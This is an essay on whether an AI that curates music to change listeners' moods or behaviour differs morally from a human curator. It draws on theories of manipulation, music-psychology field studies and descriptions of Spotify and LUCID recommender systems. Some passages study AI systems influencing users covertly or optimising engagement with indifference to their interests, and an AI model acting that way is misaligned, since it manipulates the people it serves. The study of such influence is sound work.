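# Whether it matters morally that an AI, not a person, curates a playlist for effect and does it better

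## The two curators and the moral terms needed to compare them

Curating music for effect means choosing and ordering it to change how listeners feel or what they do. People have long done this: parents sing children to sleep, runners make playlists to match the pace they want to keep, and shops pick background music with sales in mind. AI systems now do it too. Software can use a streaming service's record of what each listener has played, skipped and repeated to pick the next song to calm them, energize them or keep them listening for another half hour. Suppose software comes to produce the intended change more often or more strongly than people do. The question is whether that makes a moral difference and, if so, why.

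It helps to have cases in which as little as possible varies. Here are two, each with a human and an AI version.

Tom has been low for weeks, since he lost his job. His friend Maya puts together an hour of music for him, with quiet songs first and brighter ones later, and sends it with a note saying she hopes it will cheer him up. In the AI version, Tom's music app assembles the hour and labels it a playlist for lifting his mood. The app uses years of his listening history, and its objective (the measure its makers built it to increase) is how cheerful he reports feeling afterwards. He reports feeling better after the app's playlist than after Maya's.

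In the less friendly shop case, a supermarket manager plays slow music in the afternoons because she believes it makes customers walk more slowly, stay longer and spend more. She does not tell them why the music is slow. In the AI version, she hands the choice to software that tries different selections, compares how long customers stay, and keeps what works. Customers stay longer than they did with her selections.

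Slow music may influence shoppers less than the example supposes. In *It is all in the mix*, Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues (2011) found in a field experiment that the extra sales earlier research had credited to slow tempo depended on the music's mode, roughly whether it is major or minor. In *Effects of music in service environments*, Herrington (1996) found no observable effect of tempo or volume in a supermarket. Musical preference, which listening data record, did affect how much time and money people spent there. For the moral comparison, it is enough that the music has some effect.

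### The parity argument

A natural first thought is that the AI versions add nothing new. Maya does no wrong in sending the playlist, so how could the app do wrong by sending a better one? Spelled out, the thought runs like this:

1. The AI uses the same technique as the person: it picks and orders music so that the music shifts how listeners feel or behave.
2. The AI's selection serves the same purpose as the person's.
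3. The AI's selection has the same reach: one friend, or one shop's customers.
4. How well an influence works makes no difference to its moral status.
5. No other difference between the two versions matters either, including the difference between a person and a machine.
6. So the AI's curating has the same moral status as the person's.

Nobody seems to have published exactly this argument, but *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, substantially revised March 2026), comes close. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out content, notifications and layouts on a digital platform and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as purchases. It could easily settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a human designer had deliberately chosen them. He leaves open whether the word also applies to the algorithm.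 But his comparison is the parity thought, in which we put a person in the machine's place and judge what that person would have done.

The parity argument implies only that the two versions are both wrong or both permissible, not which. If the manager does wrong by slowing her customers down, then by the same argument the software's version is wrong too.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, though critics differ on which. Premise 1 is open to challenge because Maya and the AI may use different techniques. Maya worked from memory and a hunch. Seth Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), describes an advertisement whose wording was chosen because automated tests on huge populations, none of whom knew they were test subjects, showed that it worked best on people like its reader. A playlist made this way might still sound like Maya's. Jongepier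 and Klenk (2022), in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, likewise consider online influence a special concern, because its targets often cannot tell that anyone is manipulating them, let alone who.

Someone who denies premise 2 thinks the purposes differ even when the songs are the same. Suppose the app's makers had built it to increase minutes listened. It might still send Tom cheerful music, but his cheerfulness would be a means of keeping him listening. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) treat this kind of indifference to a person's interests, in pursuit of another aim, as one mark of impermissible influence.

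Premise 3 is plainly false of most real systems. Maya sent one playlist, while a streaming platform assembles them for millions of people. *Automatic Authorities* uses the term "stochastic manipulation", from earlier work by Benn and Lazar, for the worry that a technology may have only a small chance of influencing any one person and still influence a population. This reply is an objection to the practice as a whole, even if a single AI playlist could be as innocent as Maya's.

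That leaves the claim about results. Gabriel and colleagues reject something like premise 4 when they list success among the things that matter in judging an influence. A successful influence can do harm that a failed attempt does not, and they think that the mere likelihood of success can be enough to cause concern. But effectiveness cuts both ways. In the shop it looks like an aggravating factor, and in Tom's case it looks like a point in the app's favour, since he ends up happier. A critic of premise 4 therefore has to say when success makes an influence worse. (Premise 5 has critics too, namely those who would hold machines to a stricter standard than people whatever else is equal.)

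Some complaints about AI curation don't bear on the argument. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) sorts the common objections to influence into five families: secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity, which covers influence that serves someone else's interests or gives one group power over another. A privacy objection to the app challenges premise 1, because Maya used only what a friend knows and the app used years of records. The objection that the shop profits from its customers' dawdling belongs under exogeneity. It may be a good objection to slow music, but it doesn't count against parity because it applies equally to the manager and the software.

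### Persuasion, nudges, manipulation and coercion

Critics and defenders of AI curation use the same few terms, and much of the argument depends on them. In *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, Saghai (2013) orders kinds of influence by how much they control the person influenced. Rational persuasion, at the least controlling extreme, is getting someone to believe something willingly, or to form an intention, mainly by presenting reasons. Maya would be rationally persuading Tom if she showed him that firms in his trade were hiring. Coercion, near the other extreme, is threatening to make someone worse off if he refuses. A shop would be coercing its customers if it threatened to ban anyone who left within ten minutes. Neither playlist rationally persuades or coerces, because a slow tempo is not a reason to buy biscuits and nobody is made worse off for ignoring it.

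A nudge is an influence that works mainly through automatic thinking, removes no options and is easy to resist. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularised the word in 2008, and their stock example is a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level. Saghai makes ease of resistance part of the definition, so a person must be able to avoid the effect without effort if she does not want it. He calls an influence that is hard to resist a "behavioural prod". He also allows that a nudge may benefit only the nudger, so slow music in a shop could qualify. Tor (2026), in *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy*, prefers to define nudges by their behavioural mechanism alone, whether or not they meet any normative standard. Calling an influence a nudge therefore implies no approval on Tor's definition. Even on Saghai's, it implies only that people can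 easily resist the influence, and he says that an easily resistible influence may still lack justification.

The fact that any music will affect the customers does not by itself justify choosing it for its effect on them. Defenders of nudges often point out that something has to go at eye level, so no arrangement is neutral. The manager could say the same about tempo, since fast music and silence presumably have effects too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a counterexample to this kind of defence. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses the crowding as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He would have bumped into someone anyway, but that does not excuse what he did to his rival.

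Manipulation is the hardest of the four terms to define. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, and in ordinary speech the word is an accusation. Here it means influence that is wrong, or needs special justification, because of how it works on a person's choices. This definition leaves open the disputed question of which feature of the influence makes it objectionable.

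### Three accounts of manipulation, and what they make of Maya and the manager

Most accounts of manipulation in Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry fall into three rough groups: manipulation as bypassing reason, as tricking people into mistakes, or as applying pressure. The human versions of the cases need testing against all three first, because the parity argument can only give the AI versions whatever moral status the human versions have.

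The idea that manipulation bypasses reason comes in several strengths. On the strictest reading, the influence must produce behaviour with no input from deliberation, as in the popular (and probably inaccurate) picture of subliminal advertising. Neither Maya nor the manager does that. On the loosest reading, any non-rational influence on how someone reaches a decision counts as manipulation. That would include what the manager does, and what Maya does too if the brighter mood affected what Tom decided to do next. But this reading is too broad, because it would also include dressing up for a date and public health campaigns that use graphic pictures to put people off smoking. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum take a view in between, that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This separates the two cases. Maya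 tells Tom in her note what she is trying to do. The customers can hear the music, but most of them will not know that it is slowing them down or that somebody meant it to. A known weakness of this view is that nagging and guilt trips are done openly and still look manipulative. So Maya's openness does not quite clear her of manipulation, though the hidden influence does count against the manager.

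On the trickery account, manipulation gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, which may be a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or attention to the wrong thing. If Tom's gloom is out of proportion, Maya's playlist brings his feelings closer to the facts. If it is a fitting response to a real loss, she is cheering him beyond what the facts warrant, and a strict version of the account would count this as manipulation. Anne Barnhill's version avoids this result by adding that the fault must typically be against the person's own interest, and an hour of feeling better is not against Tom's.

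The manager tells no lies, and walking slowly is not a mistake. A charge of manipulation would have to be that customers end up buying things against their own better judgement. Noggle's recent theory allows for that charge because it treats weak-willed choices as mistakes, along with false beliefs. Whether the charge applies depends on what customers buy. It does not apply to a customer who remembers the milk because she was in no hurry.

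Pressure is the easiest to check. On this account, a manipulator makes refusal unpleasant without going as far as coercion, for example by sulking, nagging or emotional blackmail. Maya would qualify if she let Tom know that she would be hurt unless he listened and cheered up. As described, she does nothing of the kind, and the manager does nothing to make leaving early unpleasant. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way of manipulating people, so its absence does little to show that Maya and the manager aren't manipulative.

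Maya is almost blameless, but the manager needs to justify what she does, mostly because her influence is hidden. The friend case is therefore the harder test for critics of AI curation. The human version is innocent, so anything wrong with the AI version must come from replacing the person with an AI.

Some accounts fall outside these groups, such as Michael Klenk's view that manipulation is a kind of carelessness about whether an influence gives people good reasons. Applying any of the accounts to machines raises further problems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that the possible definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that each of these has its own difficulties.

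### Reasons against an act, verdicts on it, and differences of degree

Even if the slow music is manipulative, it may not follow that the manager should switch it off. Philosophers distinguish a reason against an act from a final verdict on it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies this distinction to manipulation. The strictest view is that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. This would forbid an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, a conclusion few people accept. A milder view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations may outweigh it. The mildest view is that it is wrong only *prima facie*, meaning that there is a presumption against it, which some circumstances cancel completely. Marcia Baron combines the last two views. She holds that manipulation is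 sometimes not wrong at all, as when a play works on the feelings of its audience, but that where the presumption holds, manipulation counts against an act and a good enough reason can still justify it.

Good intentions do not obviously remove the moral objection to manipulation. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend may well be right to do it, but it would still have been better to find an honest way.

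The combined view seems to fit the two curators well. If there is any presumption against Maya's playlist, the friendship and the note cancel it, much as the theatre does for the play. The manager has a real reason not to play slow music, but it has to be weighed against a pleasanter afternoon, the shop's income and the small loss to a customer, perhaps a few minutes. One can think her mildly manipulative and still think the music permissible. The AI versions could therefore differ from the human ones in two ways. Software might strengthen the reason against slow music without changing the verdict, or it might strengthen the reason enough to change the verdict, and an argument for the first claim does not by itself establish the second.

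People who find AI curation harmless often say that it differs from human curation only in degree. It would differ in degree if the AI's playlist kept customers in the shop for ten extra minutes and the person's kept them for two. It would differ in kind if the influence worked in another way, for instance if the software learned to recognise tired customers and slowed the music for them. Differences in degree can matter morally too, because when the reasons for and against an act are close to balance, a little more of the same can reverse the verdict. Shlomo Cohen, whose work the entry discusses, also argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary, so that influences shade by degrees from the innocent to the clearly manipulative. If he is right, AI curation could differ from human curation only in degree and still be manipulative.

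Saghai's scheme raises the same problem for the parity argument in a different way. A nudge and a behavioural prod can use the same means and leave the same options open, but they differ in how much control the influence has over the person. He complains that commentators confuse the two because they look only at the technique. The same slow playlist could then be a nudge at one strength and a prod at another, in which case premise 1 would be true and premise 4 might still be false.

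## How music chosen by people changes mood and behaviour

The parity argument judges an AI's playlist by the standard of a person's, so it depends on how people already use music for effect. Research in the psychology of music suggests that people like Maya and the manager mostly don't give listeners reasons. If they did, software that worked on moods would be something new.

### The routes from music to feeling

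The best-known account of how music arouses emotion comes from the psychologist Patrik Juslin. He and Daniel Västfjäll first listed six mechanisms, and Juslin later extended the list to eight. *Music-Evoked Emotions* divides these into seven that arouse everyday emotions and one, aesthetic judgement, that accounts for responses such as admiration and awe.

The fastest way music affects a listener is through a reflex. The brain stem treats some sounds as signs of something urgent, and the body reacts before the listener has time to think. Loud, very high, very low or rapidly changing sounds have this effect, according to *Thrills, chills, frissons, and skin orgasms*. Rhythm works more slowly, as the listener's breathing or heart rate drifts towards the beat. In emotional contagion, the listener hears an emotion in the music, much as they would in a voice, and comes to feel some of it. Music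 can also bring back a memory or call up a visual image, and the listener responds to the memory or image.

Learned association, which Juslin calls evaluative conditioning, doesn't require a particular memory. A piece that has often accompanied something pleasant becomes pleasant in itself. *Dynamic musical communication of core affect* suggests that listeners may have learned in this way to hear major keys as happy and minor keys as sad. The remaining everyday route is expectation. Listeners who know a style of music expect certain things to come next, and a composer can satisfy, delay or upset those expectations. *Toward a Neural Chronometry for the Aesthetic Experience of Music* summarises Vuust and Kringelbach's view that expectation matters most for musical pleasure.

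Juslin also compares the mechanisms by how conscious the listener is of each one and how far she can control it. For example, a listener can drop a daydream more easily than she can suppress a startle. So some kinds of "non-rational influence" are much easier to resist than others.

*The CODA Model* cites critics who find some of the mechanisms on Juslin's list too vague, especially contagion, and who complain that he conflates everyday emotions with aesthetic ones. Another objection concerns appraisal, a person's assessment of what a situation means for her, which many theories of emotion treat as fundamental. This objection matters here because an emotion that depends on an assessment is closer to something one can have reasons for.

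All this explains the effect of a single piece. The order of pieces can add to that effect, since some of the routes depend on what came before. A loud song is more startling after a quiet one, and listeners can form expectations about a run of songs as well as about a tune. Maya's order, quiet first and brighter later, is presumably based on the idea that a cheerful song straight away would jar on someone who feels low. This is plausible, but the experiments described below vary which music plays, not its order.

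### Muzak and the order of songs

Muzak, an American company that supplied background music to businesses from 1934, sold songs in a planned order. Its programmers put together fifteen-minute blocks in which the music gradually got faster, louder and brassier, so that workers would speed up with it. Each block was followed by fifteen minutes of silence. The company called this "stimulus progression". It recorded its own orchestras, which let it control every feature of the music, and it did not allow local franchises to alter the programmes. Workers in the factories and offices that subscribed did not choose what they heard.

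Muzak claimed that the rising blocks kept people productive and that the silences stopped them from tiring of the music. The company paid for the research behind the second claim and also had technical reasons for the silences. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, points out that hardly any research contradicts the company, though journalists often dismiss stimulus progression as pseudoscience. The lack of contrary research is a weak defence if hardly any independent researchers have tested the method. A good test would compare the progression with the same recordings in random order, with the same silences. Otherwise, an increase in output might come from having any music, or from the breaks in it.

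Companies that sell background music stopped trying to raise and lower people's energy long ago. According to Skeptoid, they now usually try to keep shoppers relaxed so that they walk slowly and buy more. The manager in the supermarket example has the same theory.

### Tempo in shops and restaurants

Her theory draws heavily on the work of Ronald Milliman, who in 1982 published an experiment carried out in one American supermarket. For nine weeks the shop played slow music, fast music or none, changing from day to day. Shoppers moved more slowly with slow music than with fast, and sales were higher. Meridian Chapters' *BPM effect research*, a blog article, gives daily sales of $16,740 with slow music and $12,112 with fast. The difference is about 38 per cent, the same increase that an acoustics researcher quoted to EarthSky, a science news site.

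The 38 per cent is the difference between slow and fast music, not between slow music and silence. *Effects of Music on Consumer Behavior*, a student review of the research, notes that shoppers' pace with slow music did not differ significantly from their pace with no music. Perhaps the fast music sped shoppers up and the slow music had very little effect.

In 1986 Milliman reported a similar experiment in a restaurant, with 1,382 customers on Fridays and Saturdays over eight weeks. Diners spent an average of 56 minutes on their meal when the music was slow and 45 when it was fast, according to Changing Minds' *Faster music*. They also spent more on alcohol when the music was slow. But the waiters served food faster when the music was fast, so the staff may account for some of the difference in time.

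Malcman, Azar and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Background Music Affect Dining Duration, Tips and Bill Amounts*, tried this again at an Italian restaurant in Tel Aviv, with 282 tables of one or two adults. They randomly assigned whole days to slow music (72 beats a minute or fewer), fast music (94 or more) or the restaurant's usual mix. Diners stayed for 80 minutes on average with slow music, 69 with the usual mix and 57 with fast. Their bills did not differ. Tips were higher with fast music than with the usual mix, after adjusting for bill size and a few other factors.

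One of the researchers recorded the data in the restaurant and could hear which music was on, which is a weakness. Still, 23 minutes is a big difference, and it came from songs already on the restaurant's playlist, played in shuffled order. But for the manager's theory to hold, slow music must also raise spending, and it didn't raise spending in Tel Aviv.

In *Background Music in Retail*, Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman (2025) tested the effect of tempo on spending in all 140 Dutch branches of a beauty chain, far more shops than any earlier study had used. For six weeks in the spring of 2024, half the branches played slow playlists and half played fast ones, which a music company had designed to differ only in tempo. Takings did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the estimated effect of slow music was slightly negative. The margin of error allows for a gain of a little over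 a tenth in most types of branch, but not for one near 38 per cent.

Krywuczky and colleagues did find that slow music raised sales to members of the chain's loyalty scheme. Regular customers, who hear the music most, may be the ones it affects, but the result calls for caution. The researchers also analysed spending per customer and new memberships but left those results out for lack of space, so it is hard to know how many chances there were of a positive result. And if members bought more while total takings stayed flat, either other customers bought less or the total is too noisy to show a small gain.

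Earlier field studies are mostly small and don't agree. In Krywuczky and colleagues' list, slow music raised spending among 62 customers of one restaurant, but tempo had no significant effect on ten groups of diners in another or in Herrington's supermarket. Malcman and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool many studies. In one, by Kämpfe and colleagues, the effects of background music depended on the context and sometimes did not appear. In the other, on tourism and hospitality, Trompeta and colleagues found that tempo had no significant effect on spending or even on length of stay. The 23 minutes in Tel Aviv therefore look unusual.

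Adrian North, a psychologist who has studied music in shops for decades, is more confident. He wrote in The Conversation that the "right" music typically increases sales by 10 to 20 per cent. That may be true of some kinds of music in some shops, but it looks optimistic as a claim about tempo.

### Wine, pens and dubious requests

North's best-known experiment looked at whether music affects which product people choose. North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999), in *The influence of in-store music on wine selections*, played French and German music on alternate days for two weeks from a supermarket display of French and German wines. According to Browne's (1997) New York Times report, *Chardonnay Chauvinism*, the display held four wines from each country, all similar in price and dryness, and the researchers swapped the positions of the bottles halfway through. The Los Angeles Times' *Background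 Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* reports that customers bought 40 bottles of French wine and 8 of German when French accordion music was playing. With German beer-cellar music, they bought 12 French and 22 German.

Of the 44 buyers who answered a questionnaire, only six said that the music had influenced their choice. (The Independent reported different figures: of 86 people who explained why they had chosen their wine, one mentioned the music.)

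The customers could hear the accordion, but most of them didn't notice its effect on them. The Los Angeles Times thought that the result lent new legitimacy to the idea of subliminal advertising, but that relies on messages nobody can consciously hear, which seem not to work. Egermann, Kopiez and Reuter (2006), in *Is there an effect of subliminal messages in music on choice behavior?*, mixed the name of a drink into a piece of pop music 108 times in just under three minutes, below the level at which listeners would notice it. It made no difference to which drink the listeners chose, whether they were students or children.

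The wine result rests on 82 bottles from one display, and a later attempt to reproduce it failed. *In-store selection of wine* (2003) reports that music from a particular country had no significant effect on what 435 visitors to a wine shop bought. The original result may have been a fluke, or people who go to a specialist wine shop may already know what they want. North told The Independent that music would not sway a customer who had come in for a particular wine, only one without strong preferences.

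In *The influence of background music on shopping behavior*, Areni and Kim found that customers in an American wine shop chose more expensive bottles when the shop played classical music than when it played chart music, though they didn't buy more wine.

A famous result on music in advertising has also been hard to replicate. In 1982 Gerald Gorn reported that people tended to choose a pen in the colour they had seen advertised to music they liked. FORRT's replication atlas, in its record for *The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior*, lists two later attempts to repeat the result. One failed, and the other found a weak effect for products to which people give little thought and none for products that matter more to them. This fits North's remark about wine and a later study by North, Lorraine Sheridan and Charles Areni. According to the Association for Psychological Science's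 *Background Music Influences Buying Behavior*, they found that people were more susceptible to music that matched a product when their minds were busy with something else. If the pattern holds, music has most influence when people are paying least attention to the choice. A defender of shop music could argue that such choices are usually trivial, and a critic could reply that the music works best on people who are in no position to notice.

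Naomi Ziv's *Music and compliance* (2015) reports two studies that are morally less comfortable, because the behaviour in them was unkind. In the first, a male researcher asked people taking part in an obligatory experiment to phone another participant and tell her she could not take part. In the second, a female researcher asked volunteers to phone a student and tell her she would not be getting course material someone had promised her. The only explanation in both was that the researcher didn't feel like it. More people complied when pleasant, familiar music was playing than without music.

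Ziv measured mood and found no difference between the groups. According to the British Psychological Society, she speculates that familiar music may create a sense of closeness between the people who hear it, but she did not test this. Because she compared the music with silence, it's also unclear whether the music had to be pleasant or whether any familiar sound would have had the same effect.

*What can help persuade people to do unethical things?* (2011) presents an abstract of three related studies that used invented radio adverts promoting cheating, some with background music chosen by people rather than software. Listeners remembered less of the adverts when they had music. When the music was cheerful, listeners were also less aware that the message was unethical and more willing to accept the product. The music seems to have distracted them from what mattered, so it might count as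 manipulative even if manipulation always involves some kind of trickery.

### Few reasons, whoever picks the songs

The music in these cases didn't give anyone a reason for what they did. Accordion music is not evidence that the French wine is better, and a pleasant song doesn't make it more acceptable to let a student down. Music can sometimes provide reasons, since lyrics can state them and the quality of a piece is a reason to admire it. A song might also remind Tom of a bad patch he got through before, which would be a decent reason to think he will get through this one. But Maya puts the bright songs at the end simply because she expects them to cheer him up, as bright songs tend to do.

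This is a problem for one quick objection to AI curation, which is that it changes people without engaging their reason. The objection relies on a general principle, roughly that it is always wrong to set out to change what people feel or do by non-rational means. That principle is too broad in the same way as the loosest definition of manipulation, because it implies that Maya and any parent who sings a lullaby are acting wrongly. North defends shop music by comparing it with painting the walls and giving the staff a nice uniform. He is answering people who think shops degrade music by using it to sell baked beans, but his examples also apply here, because the principle would rule out choosing a wall colour for its calming effect.

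A critic could accept the consequence and say that Maya does wrong. The app would then do wrong too, but for the same reason, so the parity argument would still hold. More plausibly, a critic could say that non-rational influence is wrong only *pro tanto*, and that friendship easily outweighs the wrong in Maya's case. But that objection still counts slightly, and equally, against both playlists. The critic needs a narrower principle, such as one against non-rational influence that people cannot notice, or that leads them to act against their own interests. Under principles like these, Maya does nothing wrong, but the shop that plays the accordion may well do so. Such principles might also apply to software more often than to people, but showing that would take a separate argument.

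The experiments are a problem for defenders of AI curation too. People have long used music to influence one another by non-rational means, but that does not mean they have been good at it. Most of the evidence suggests that music in shops has changed what people spend by only a little, if at all. People may tolerate background music partly because its effect is so weak. If so, their tolerance is a poor guide to what they should think of music that reliably influences them.

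### Whether listeners invite the effect

Someone might reply that music is special because listeners ask for its effects. People put on sad songs because they want to feel sad for a while, and runners want a beat that helps them keep going. Listeners who ask for an effect have little reason to complain when they get it. On this view, Maya's playlist is innocent because Tom read her note, knew what she intended and pressed play. The critic could still condemn non-rational influence that nobody asked for.

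This has some merit, because it explains why Maya seems so much more innocent than the manager, whose customers came in for groceries and can't escape the music without leaving. Muzak's office workers had even less choice, since they couldn't easily leave. Some shops play music to drive away people who dislike it, and that can't be justified by saying those people asked for it. EarthSky describes shops in Britain and Australia that play easy-listening music to disperse teenagers, and the Co-op, a British supermarket chain, reported 70 per cent less petty crime after it tried classical music outside 105 of its stores. The evidence that this works is circumstantial.

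But choosing to hear music doesn't mean inviting all of its effects. Someone who puts on music she likes is asking to enjoy it, but if Ziv is right, it may also make her more willing to pass on a nasty message, with no change of mood to warn her. Similarly, a customer who enjoys the accordion has not asked for help in choosing wine. It is hard to invite an effect that one doesn't know about, and most of the buyers in North's experiment apparently didn't know that the music was affecting their choice.

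Influencing someone with music can be innocent even if they didn't ask for it. A baby doesn't ask for a lullaby, but singing one is presumably fine because the baby needs to sleep and the parent sings for the baby's sake. So although it counts against the manager that nobody asked for the slow music, that alone can't make playing it wrong.

The reply also does little to distinguish people from machines, because listeners can invite an app's influence just as they invite a friend's. Tom didn't ask for Maya's playlist. If he opens his music app and picks a playlist for lifting his mood, he has asked for the effect more directly than he ever asked Maya. It is harder to say what he has agreed to. He probably imagines that the app does something like what Maya did, with much more music to choose from. If it works in some other way, he may not have agreed to that.

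## How an AI curates for effect, and whether it does so more effectively

Maya thought about Tom and guessed what would help. His app has more music to choose from, but it probably also chooses differently. Software of the kind that streaming services have described gives each song a score, which often has little to do with mood, and picks the song with the highest one.

### How a streaming service picks the next song

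*Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Spotify tried out on its own listeners. The system aimed to get people to play songs to the end, which the researchers treated as a stand-in for satisfaction.

A listener starts a session by picking a general kind of music, such as indie pop, and the software chooses from a pool of songs that fit. It uses data on each song, such as its tempo, key and popularity, and on each listener's tastes and past behaviour, as well as circumstances such as the time of day.

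Tomasi and colleagues used data like these to build a "user model", in effect a simulated listener. Given a person and a song, the model estimates how likely the person is to finish the song, skip it, or play it for more than a set number of seconds. The researchers collected examples for the model by shuffling the songs in a number of real listening sessions and recording what people did. The shuffling presumably keeps a song's usual place in a playlist from distorting the model's estimate of its appeal.

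The software then chooses the songs one at a time, because there are about 10⁸⁹ ways to fill a thirty-song playlist from a pool of a thousand, far too many to compare. It assigns a value to every song in the pool and takes the song with the highest value. The simulated listener returns a reward, the estimated chance that the real listener would finish that song. The software uses the reward to correct its values, then goes on to the next song. Computer scientists call this kind of trial and correction reinforcement learning.

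### One correction, with numbers

In its simplest form, the rule is to choose the song with the highest predicted reward and then move the prediction part of the way towards the reward observed:

new prediction = old prediction + step size × (observed reward − old prediction)

Suppose the software puts the chance that Tom will finish song A at 0.60 and song B at 0.58, so it plays A. It then moves its prediction for A a tenth of the way (a step size of 0.1) toward the result, which is 1 if Tom finishes the song and 0 if he skips it. If he skips it, the prediction falls to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.54. That is below B's 0.58, so the software will play B next time. If he finishes it, the prediction rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. The step is small so that one skip, perhaps because the phone rang, does not count for too much.

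This version looks only at the song about to play. Spotify's software used a fuller rule that also counts what the song leads to:

value of a song = its own reward + discount × value of the best song to play after it

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A cheerful song straight away might have a reward of 0.7 but leave Tom in a state where the best follow-up is worth only 0.5. With a discount of 0.9, its value is 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.15. A quiet song might have a reward of 0.6 but leave him in a state where the best follow-up is worth 0.9, which gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.41. The quiet song therefore goes first, as it does in Maya's order. Software could arrive at this order from listening records alone, without a theory about what sad people can bear to hear.

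Spotify's software had no way to find the best order for the songs in a playlist. Tomasi and colleagues trained it with a simulated listener whose response to a song did not depend on the songs before it, so the order made no difference to the predicted rewards. They also built a simulated listener for whom earlier songs did matter, which predicted real behaviour more accurately but made the software much harder to train.

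The worked example also simplifies by having Tom's skips change the values immediately. The corrections actually took place in training, against the simulated listener, and the version that real people heard was fixed. A real skip can still have an effect later if it goes into the records that engineers use to build the next simulated listener.

### When the objective is a mood

The same technology can be used to influence how people feel. LUCID, a Canadian company, runs music apps for people who want to relax, sleep, concentrate or feel more energetic, and for older patients, many of whom have dementia. *Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes the software behind these apps. Listeners can rate their mood before and after a session on two scales, valence (how pleasant the mood is) and arousal (how alert or worked up they feel). Calm, for example, is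 a pleasant mood with low arousal.

LUCID's simulated listener predicts both of these, along with how much of a song the person will play (engagement) and whether they will give it a thumbs up. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × rating + w₂ × engagement + w₃ × valence + w₄ × arousal

Each weight can be anything from −1 to 1. To calm someone, one might set valence at 0.5, arousal at −0.5 and the others at zero. A slow piano piece with a predicted valence of 0.7 and arousal of 0.3 would then score 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20. A dance hit with a valence of 0.8 and arousal of 0.9 would score 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, so the piano piece would rank higher. If only engagement counted, and the listener was more likely to finish the dance hit, the order would reverse, even though the predictions were the same. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides what the playlist is for. Chan and colleagues counted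 only valence and arousal in their experiments.

The researchers didn't let the software experiment on real people while it was learning. They thought it wrong to experiment with the feelings of someone with dementia, who may be unable to skip a distressing song or tell anyone about it. Instead, they first trained the software to imitate LUCID's existing system. Then they looked for songs that listeners had responded to badly and used the simulated listener to find replacements likely to get a better response. A penalty kept the new software from differing too much from the old system.

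Some systems use the iso principle, a rule of thumb from music therapists, who begin with music that matches the patient's present mood and gradually change it towards the desired mood. In an earlier LUCID app, described in *Developing a music-based digital therapeutic to help manage the neuropsychiatric symptoms*, the listener marks their mood on a grid of valence and arousal, and the software plans a sequence from there to the target. Maya seems to have come up with the same idea.

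Software can also respond to signals that a friend has no access to. *AI-driven music intervention based on five-tone theory for anxiety* tested a system on forty anxious students, who wore wristbands that measured heart rhythm and sweating. The system analysed the readings every thirty seconds, and if they suggested rising tension, it slowed the tempo and simplified the melody of the music it was generating. But this feasibility study only compared measurements before and after, so it doesn't show whether the students would have relaxed as much with a favourite album.

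### Asking for a playlist in words

Since late 2025, some listeners have been able to state the effect they want. Spotify's *You’re in Control* announced Prompted Playlist that December for paying subscribers in New Zealand. The listener types a description and, according to Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify*, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns it into a playlist.

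By February 2026, Spotify's Prompted Playlist had reached six more countries, including the United States and Britain. *Prompted Playlist in Beta Coming to Premium Listeners in More Markets* includes a sample request for "mood-boosting indie-pop" to play while getting ready for a night out. The playlist draws on everything the listener has played since joining, as well as on charts and trends, and it can refresh daily or weekly. Each song comes with one line explaining why it was included.

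In July 2026, Spotify began testing a chatbot in its app that listeners can talk to when choosing music. It was available in English to adult subscribers in the United States, Ireland and Sweden (Siddiqui, 2026, *Spotify is putting a conversational chatbot right inside its app*). Listeners can correct it as they go, with requests such as "make it more upbeat" (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify Premium users can now 'talk to' the app to choose music*). The same article mentions a rival feature on YouTube Music, Ask Music, which also works from a description.

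These features bring the app closer to Maya in one respect, because a remark is more informative than a skip. Someone who skips a song may dislike it, or may have heard it twice that morning. But a request for cheerful music shows only what the listener wants. Unless someone asks afterwards whether the listener feels more cheerful, the software has no measure of success. Spotify's announcements do not mention any such question. The company has said little about how the conversational version works, though it told reporters that it combines Spotify's own AI with models from several other firms.

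### Finished songs are not better moods

Even if "more effectively" means only that people finish more songs, Spotify's published test is less impressive than one might expect. For a week, Tomasi and colleagues randomly divided two million listeners among five systems: the new software, Spotify's usual playlist software, a ranking taken straight from the simulated listener, a simple rule that matched songs to tastes, and a random order. None of the systems was a person choosing songs. The random order did badly. The new software did better than the random order and the simple rule, but not clearly better than Spotify's usual software. Listeners finished about 10 per cent more songs per session with the new software than with the usual software, but the margin of error was wide for such a big test, running from 27 per cent fewer to 47 per cent more.

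Even a clear win would have told us little about moods. People leave songs playing because they like them or because they are busy, for example in the shower. A miserable person may play a sad album from beginning to end. Chan and colleagues likewise say of their own field that a song can hold a listener's attention without changing her feelings in the intended direction.

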